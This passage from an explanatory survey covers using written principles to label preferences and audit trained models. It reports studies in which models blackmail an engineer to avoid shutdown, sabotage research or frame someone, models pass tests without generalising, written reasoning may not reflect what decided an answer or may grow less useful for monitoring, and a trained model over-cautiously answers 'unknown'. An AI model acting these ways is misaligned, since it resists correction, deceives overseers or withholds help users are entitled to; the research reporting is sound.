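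Each document has ten parts, including required elements, exclusions, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, so a request for a bomb threat against nobody in particular doesn't count as harassment. To improve a document, models from different companies label the same conversations. An AI system traces each disagreement to an unclear passage and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

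GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 0.4 when given the full document. This 57-fold reduction was the largest of 30. In the smallest, the rate fell from 2.5 to 1.7.

The rates are weighted to match real traffic, in which Cisco's existing system flagged only 0.88% of conversations as possible harassment. The sample had 1,000 ordinary conversations and 200 flagged ones. After weighting, a disagreement about an ordinary conversation adds about 1 to the rate, while one about a flagged conversation adds only 0.044. A rate of 0.4 therefore means that the models agreed on all the ordinary conversations and disagreed on about nine of the 200 flagged ones. Much of the improvement came from no longer labelling harmless material, such as fiction or insults aimed at the chatbot, as harassment.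 That is valuable for a content filter, but preference labelling doesn't have a similarly large share of easy cases.

Berlin and Swanda also compared three people with three models reading the same documents. The table converts their rates into the number of prompts, out of 392 from the safety benchmark HarmBench, on which each group was not unanimous about intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
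|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 17 | 15 |
| Non-violent crime | 118 | 33 |
| Hate speech | 9 | 5 |

The difference is large only for non-violent crime, and a single rule may explain most of it. About 100 of the prompts resembled a request to download a copyrighted film for free. The document lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators didn't flag these prompts. A short reminder to the annotators might have fixed this. Still, the models applied a rule that most of the annotators overlooked or rejected, and the models can read a revised document without retraining.

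Not every model could use the documents well. GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed with Opus about harassing intent in 5.9 of every 1,000 conversations. When the two disagreed overall, Nano had flagged the conversation and Opus had not in 93% of cases, often because Nano responded to harmful words without applying the exclusions. An open model with 20 billion parameters, designed to read safety policies, did nearly as well as the leading models. A small team could run that model itself, but other cheap models may not be adequate judges.

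### Length alone does not settle hard cases

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models OpenAI's complete Model Spec, a long document on how the company's models should behave, and asked them to judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of models agreed only 68% to 77% of the time, similar to the agreement Clifford and colleagues found with 30 short principles.

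The team made the requests deliberately difficult by generating them from pairs of conflicting values. In one, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted a response that left out both topics, because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions broke the requirement to be factual. Both readings are reasonable, and deciding between them would take a ruling on deliberate omissions rather than more text about the importance of facts.

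Caputo recommends adding such rulings to Constitutional AI, as human decisions on a varied set of cases. Berlin and Swanda's documents already work this way, which may explain their success better than their length does. Even so, their leading models still had 191 disagreements. Most of those the team checked were ambiguous cases in which the models relied on different passages of the same document. To settle them, a person had to apply their own view of how suspicious to be of the user, which the documents were meant to fix but did not.

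### Criteria from 70 preference pairs

Writing hundreds of lines takes time, so a small team might prefer to extract criteria from a few labels. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this, also called Auto-Rubric. A language model writes criteria for one pair and checks whether a judge using them picks the correct response. If not, it rewrites them, up to ten times. The program then selects a varied set from all the criteria and stops when new pairs add little. With HelpSteer3's human labels, this took 70 pairs and produced about 60 criteria, which the program grouped under five headings.

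The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the average over four tests of judges and reward models, including RewardBench 2. In the first four rows, the judge is the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

| Method | RewardBench 2 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Standard prompt written by people | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.7% | 84.5% |
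| Criteria from 70 pairs | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork reward model based on Qwen 3 8B | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 90.9% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that their criteria beat the Qwen-based Skywork model, which was trained on 26 million pairs, but the Llama-based Skywork model is well ahead of both. On RewardBench 2, a ready-made prompt that needs no labels achieved more than two thirds of the criteria's gain, although it helped much less on average. The judge compared the responses ten times for each item on that benchmark and took a majority vote, whereas a reward model scores each response once.

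The criteria are also very general, with headings that include factual accuracy, following the user's requirements, and clear presentation. A capable judge can already interpret these, so the 70 pairs may mostly have prompted it to check for them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a weaker judge, improved only from 43.8% to 45.4% with the same criteria.

For a general assistant, this is still good value. At $1.30 each, 70 human labels cost $91, and the criteria can then guide the labelling of thousands of pairs. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on such labels. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, their model scored 57.0% after a correction for style, compared with 50.3% for a model trained on a Skywork reward model's labels. Without the correction, the Skywork version scored slightly higher.

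The hospital would get less from the method. At $17 per comparison, 70 labels from doctors would cost about $1,190, more than twice its budget. Findeis and colleagues recovered simple rules from 30 artificial pairs, such as preferring cats to dogs, but treatment rules have many exceptions that 30 pairs would not reveal. Xie and colleagues warn that criteria from general conversations may miss what matters in a specialised field. The hospital could still use a few labelled pairs to check that a judge correctly applies principles its doctors wrote.

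Extracted criteria also need checking. *C2* (2026) took 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and had two models write criteria for them. Each model produced both a helpful set and a misleading one for at least 93% of the pairs, so criteria that sound sensible can still lead a judge to the wrong response. In Findeis and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the steps that test and filter principles hurt results more than any other change.

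### What detail buys and costs

A long document adds little to the cost of AI labels. If 300 lines contain about 6,000 tokens, having a model read them once costs about 0.4 cents at the average price in Clifford and colleagues' experiments, or about $41 for 10,000 labels. As with a short constitution, the main expense is the time of the people who write it, who also have to check a longer text for contradictions between rulings.

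A precise rule can make models agree closely on labels that people would reject. Berlin and Swanda's first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it missed 65% of the cases that human annotators considered harassment, including many requests to invent defamatory stories about politicians. After several revisions, it still missed 48%. An auditor can at least trace such errors to the line responsible.

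Detail can also make a text harder to publish. Berlin and Swanda have not released their documents because the descriptions and examples of harmful behaviour could help people misuse AI, so outsiders must trust the company that wrote the rules. Medical or legal principles would rarely have this problem, although worked examples based on real patients or clients would need careful editing.

A team with little money can start with a page of principles and two capable judges from different companies. If both judges label the same 200 pairs, their disagreements show where the principles need to be more specific, and the labels should cost only a few dollars. People should also check some of the pairs the judges agree on.

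## Whether the trained model follows its principles

A trained model may break the principles behind its labels even when two judges agree on every label. Preference training makes some responses more probable on a limited set of prompts, but it does not store the rule that produced the labels, so an auditor has to test the finished model. In such tests, one model became safer but did worse on some of its principles, and another learned to pass a test without improving in separate audits.

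### Safer overall, worse on some principles

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested models against each principle separately. Their baseline was OrpoLlama-3-8B, a Llama model with general preference training. They used ORPO to train two more models on 11,230 conversations from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. The preferred response in each conversation depended on principles drawn at random, from a set of 58 based on Anthropic's constitution for one model and from 15 of those 58 for the other.

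The team chose the 15 principles by looking at which responses each principle favoured in 300 other conversations. They dropped principles that duplicated others or did not group consistently with any others. Both trained models did better than the baseline on safety tests and lost no general ability.

| Test | Baseline | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
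| Refusing misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The team also had all three models answer 300 new prompts and asked a judge which response better satisfied each of the 58 principles. On average, the trained models beat the baseline only about 46% of the time, though an auditor with only the previous table would probably conclude that the constitution had worked. The table below shows some of the best and worst results.

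| Principle | In the set of 15? | Win rate, 58 principles | Win rate, 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression | Yes | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Caution about medical advice | No | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Respect for human rights | No | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Friendly response | No | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Humanity first | Yes | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Ethical sensitivity | Yes | 23.3% | 21.0% |

With 300 comparisons per principle, the margin of error is at most six points, so chance does not explain the gap between the top and bottom rows. A shortage of labels per principle is not a good explanation either. If each conversation used one principle, each principle in the set of 58 was used for about 190 labels, and each in the set of 15 for about 750. Ethical sensitivity was in both sets, but the model trained with roughly four times as many labels for it did no better.

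Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow narrow prohibitions more easily than broad ideals. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were about what to avoid, and eight of the ten with the lowest were about what to do. But the principle with the lowest win rate, ethical sensitivity, was worded as something to avoid.

The responses may be a better explanation. The team did not rewrite HH-RLHF's responses, so each label could only mark the better of two existing ones. If neither is friendly, a correct label under the friendliness principle still marks an unfriendly response as preferred. ORPO then trains the model to imitate that response, which could make the model less friendly even if every label is correct. Revising the responses first, as Constitutional AI does, would reduce this problem.

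The judge is the weakest part of the experiment because it was also an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In a separate test with 185 principles, its choices matched human preferences only 57.8% of the time on average. Those people were not applying the principles, so a mismatch may not be a mistake, but the result gives little reason to trust the judge on abstract principles such as ethical sensitivity. The judge also had to pick a winner each time, so a losing response may still have satisfied the principle. Repeating all 17,400 comparisons for one model with a stronger judge would cost under $174, at less than a cent per judgement.

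In the separate test, positively worded principles had 27% higher odds of matching human choices, a difference of about six percentage points. But the trained models tended to do worse on such principles, so a team that selects principles by how well they predict existing labels may not get the ones its model will follow best.

### Tests based on a company's own text

A win rate compares two models, but an auditor usually wants to know how often one model follows its principles. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes and tests a minimum standard called three-way consistency, which requires a company's model to satisfy the company's published principles as judged by a model from the same company.

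1. They divide the text into statements, such as one from OpenAI asking the assistant to be rationally optimistic.
2. GPT-4.1 invents situations that would test a statement, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and turns them into prompts.
3. GPT-4.1 also answers the prompts and scores the answers from 1 to 5. The scores guide the next round of prompts.
4. The team keeps 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the scores, and checks a small sample by hand.
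5. Each model under test answers the prompts. A judge model reads the statement, some examples and the answer, and decides whether the answer complies.

The team generated 2,360 prompts from 118 statements and tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

| Company | Statements | Three-way consistency |
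|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 64% |

Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results, so a judge's bias towards its own company's models probably does not explain the scores. The ranking is less well supported because the test used a different text for each company's models. Google's text was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, so its score shows how well Gemini models follow rules meant for another system. A company could also improve its score by publishing vaguer statements.

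The team spread the prompts evenly across GPT-4.1's scores, deliberately including many on which it did badly. OpenAI's 75.9% therefore does not mean that one answer in four breaks the rules in ordinary use. Choosing prompts partly for GPT-4.1's weaknesses may also have made other companies' models look better by comparison.

Real conversations would give a more representative sample than invented prompts. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed the values that Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations. Outsiders rarely have access to such data, so they usually have to invent prompts.

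Using the same model to answer and to judge can also hide mistakes. If a model interprets "rationally optimistic" as promising success, it may promise the student success and then approve its own answer. A judge from another company might catch this, unless it misinterprets the statement in the same way.

Low compliance scores need checking too. Under OpenAI's statement on imminent harm, the assistant should acknowledge its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these verdicts to both the wording of the statement and the judges' literal reading of it. They found the problem by reading the judges' explanations, because compliance rates alone would not have revealed it.

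A compliance rate means little without the written principles it was measured against, because some behaviours follow one company's principles and violate another's. OpenAI wanted most refusals to be a single sentence with no lecture. Claude models often failed to meet this standard because they explained their refusals at length, but Anthropic had developed Constitutional AI partly to get models to explain their refusals.

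A small team can use the method to test 15 principles with 20 prompts each, and the 300 judgements cost less than $3. But with 20 prompts, a compliance rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The team should write more prompts for its most important principles and have people read the failures before retraining the model.

### Correct behaviour and the reasons for it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested more directly whether good examples produce good behaviour in other situations. It used fictional scenarios in which a model works as an agent and can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

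| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed correct behaviour in a situation much like the test, but the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. To get examples with more reasoning, the team gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. The actions in these examples were equally correct, but the explanations were better.

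The advice data looked much less like the test, because a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma and the model only had to give advice. Training on it still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about situations similar to the test.

The approaches differed more in a separate automated audit, where training on cases similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same weakness. Anthropic had trained it on cases similar to the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A good score on a public test is therefore weak evidence if the developer trained on similar cases, so auditors should keep some of their prompts secret.

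Claude drafted each answer in the advice data, then rewrote it using the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution. When the team left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting step closely resembles revision in the original Constitutional AI, except that the original used a principle drawn at random.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models, in the style of pretraining, on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

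Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from question-and-answer conversations. Those that remembered more of it also tended to blackmail less often, so they had not simply memorised the words. But they still gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. An auditor who only asks a model to state its principles could therefore be misled about how it will act.

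These results are encouraging, but they come from three kinds of scenario, older Claude models and a team that tried many datasets. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), describing the work of Anthropic's own interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, and it is compatible with the earlier findings. Training on some datasets does generalise to new situations, but a developer cannot assume that training on its own data will.

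Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals, and promises to report differences openly, for example in its models' system cards. Better tools for fixing known failures do not remove this uncertainty. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to reduce ten kinds of failure and improved the target benchmarks for all ten, but Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

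For a small team, advice data is the most affordable of these ideas. At $10 per million tokens, 3 million tokens would cost $30, though drafts and rewrites might make the total several times higher. The hospital could generate conversations in which a nurse asks how to handle a difficult case, then have a model rewrite each answer to follow the relevant treatment rule. It is unclear whether a small open model would generalise from such data as well as Claude did.

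### Principles supplied at run time

Another approach is to train a model to apply whatever principles it receives. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the principles in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The model then writes a draft, decides whether to revise it, and if so writes a critique and a final answer. Because the principles are in the prompt, a hospital could change a treatment rule without retraining the model.

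The training needs no human preference labels. The team used up to about 28,000 prompts and 125 general principles that earlier studies had drawn from people's views about AI. It first fine-tuned each model on examples in which GPT-4.1 had judged, criticised and revised the model's drafts, then trained it using reinforcement learning with GRPO. During this second stage, a judge compared each draft with the original model's answer and each revision with its draft, so the model could be rewarded for improving both its drafts and its revisions.

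With four responses per prompt, this takes up to eight comparisons and one ranking, so ten thousand prompts would need up to 90,000 judgements. At under a cent each, these would cost less than $900. A team can avoid this cost by using the original model as the judge. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the version trained with the original model as judge won 89.2% of comparisons against the original model given a system prompt. The version trained with a stronger judge won 94.7%, and the version trained by fine-tuning alone won 78.2%.

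Across five models and 16 new principles, the trained version beat the original model 82.5–94.7% of the time, even though the original had the same principles in its system prompt. The table gives results for two harder comparisons and for violations. Prompted revision means asking the original model, without any training, to criticise and revise its answer.

| Model | Win rate against prompted revision, new principles | Win rate against a system prompt, medical principles | Change in violations of new principles, compared with a system prompt |
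|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 84.2% | −5.3 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 88.6% | −4.6 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.2% | 82.9% | −1.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 63.0% | −2.7 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 86.9% | 90.5% | −8.2 points |

For the last column, a judge scored each response from 1 to 5 on every principle and counted a 1 or 2 as a violation. A 2 means only that the judge disagreed that the response followed the principle, though Bell and colleagues describe both scores as serious violations. Violations of the new principles fell significantly for all five models. With medical principles, they fell significantly only for Mistral and Tülu.

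The medical results are also less relevant to the hospital than they seem. The prompts were adversarial, so most of the responses were refusals. The test mainly measured how well a model declines improper requests rather than how well it answers medical questions, such as those about paracetamol.

Longer answers may explain part of the gains. On the new principles, Tülu's final answers averaged 255 tokens after training, compared with 84 for the original model with a system prompt. The team checked the effect of length only against prompted revision. When the trained model's answer was no longer than the revised one, it still won about 75% of comparisons for Tülu and Mistral, but only 45% for Olmo 3 7B.

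The team also asked 162 people to check the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. On the new principles, the judge agreed with the majority of people on 97% of comparisons between the trained model and a system prompt, but on only 61% of those between the trained model and prompted revision. People still preferred the trained model to prompted revision in 75% of 76 comparisons, so the advantage is probably real but less precisely measured than the table suggests.

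The legal results, which the team left out of its main comparison, were much worse. With 12 legal principles, the trained Qwen model beat the original model given a system prompt only 15.8% of the time. With all 53, it won 48.7% of the time. The team concluded that its judge might be unreliable on legal principles. People who compared legal answers preferred the trained model's, but none of the answers they saw came from Qwen.

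### A difficult comparison for Constitutional AI

Bell and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 7B with Constitutional AI. Their method beat that version 77.1% of the time on the new principles, 72.4% on medical principles and 59.0% on financial ones. Both models received the principles in their system prompts.

The comparison used principles that neither model had seen in training, which made it a difficult test for Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on a fixed set of principles. It shows that Reflect-Reasoning adapts better to new principles, but not that it is better for a team whose principles rarely change. The Constitutional AI version also used one round of revision and DPO, with a single choice of settings, and its answers were less than half as long as Reflect-Reasoning's, so a stronger version might have done better.

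Reflect-Reasoning also costs more to use. It generated an average of 1,424 tokens per prompt, compared with 238 for a system prompt alone. At $10 per million tokens, 100,000 answers would cost about $1,200 more. A team with many users and a stable constitution might save money by training the model on it instead.

One safety test found a failure that did not show up in the win rates. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has questions such as which of two people did something. Only some of the questions include enough information to answer them. Under the principles, the model was supposed to base its answer on the context, and to say that the answer was unknown only when the context did not settle it.

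| Model, with these principles | Correct when the context was insufficient | Correct when the context gave the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 48.8% |
| After Reflect-Reasoning | 97.0% | 5.4% |

The trained model nearly always answered "unknown", even when the context gave the answer. This breaks the instruction to use the context, although it looks cautious and reduces measured bias. When the team supplied principles that told the model to rely on stereotypes, it still usually answered "unknown". That is welcome, but it also shows that the supplied principles were not the only influence on the model's behaviour. An auditor should include questions that have a definite right answer under each principle, because a judge comparing two plausible responses may miss this kind of failure.

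### Whether written reasoning shows what decided the answer

Reflect-Reasoning records a draft, a critique and a final answer for every response. Suppose one of the hospital's principles is not to withhold standard dosing information. The model drafts a refusal to the paracetamol question, criticises the draft for breaking that principle, and then gives the daily limit. This record appears to show which principle changed the answer.

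The training gives reason to doubt that the model follows its principles. The judge rewarded better drafts and better final answers, and the program rewarded the right format, but neither checked whether the critique explained the change. A false explanation followed by a good answer would receive as much reward as a true one.

The reward also encouraged revision whether or not a principle called for it. By default, one part of the reward gave 1 point for a revision that beat the draft, −0.3 for a revision that lost, and 0 for keeping the draft. Ignoring ties, revising therefore raised the expected score on that part if the revision won more than 23% of the time. After training, four of the models revised 91–100% of their drafts. A model that nearly always revises may be giving reasons for revisions it would have made anyway.

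Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot rule out final answers that do not follow from the written reasoning. The examples in Kutasov and colleagues' study show that explanations in training data can change a model's behaviour, but they do not show that the model's own explanations are accurate.

The problem may be growing in larger models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activations, which outsiders can use only if they have access to the model.

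An auditor can still test whether a particular explanation matters. For the paracetamol question, the simplest test is to remove the principle about dosing information and generate several new answers. If the model gives the limit just as often, that principle probably did not decide the answer, although another principle may have had the same effect.

With an open model, the auditor can also replace the critique with one that approves of the refusal, then let the model write the final answer. If that answer still gives the limit, the critique had little influence. A third test is to insert a draft that doctors have already approved and see whether the model invents a fault in it. Each test costs a few cents, but the auditor should repeat it on many questions, because a critique may determine only some answers.
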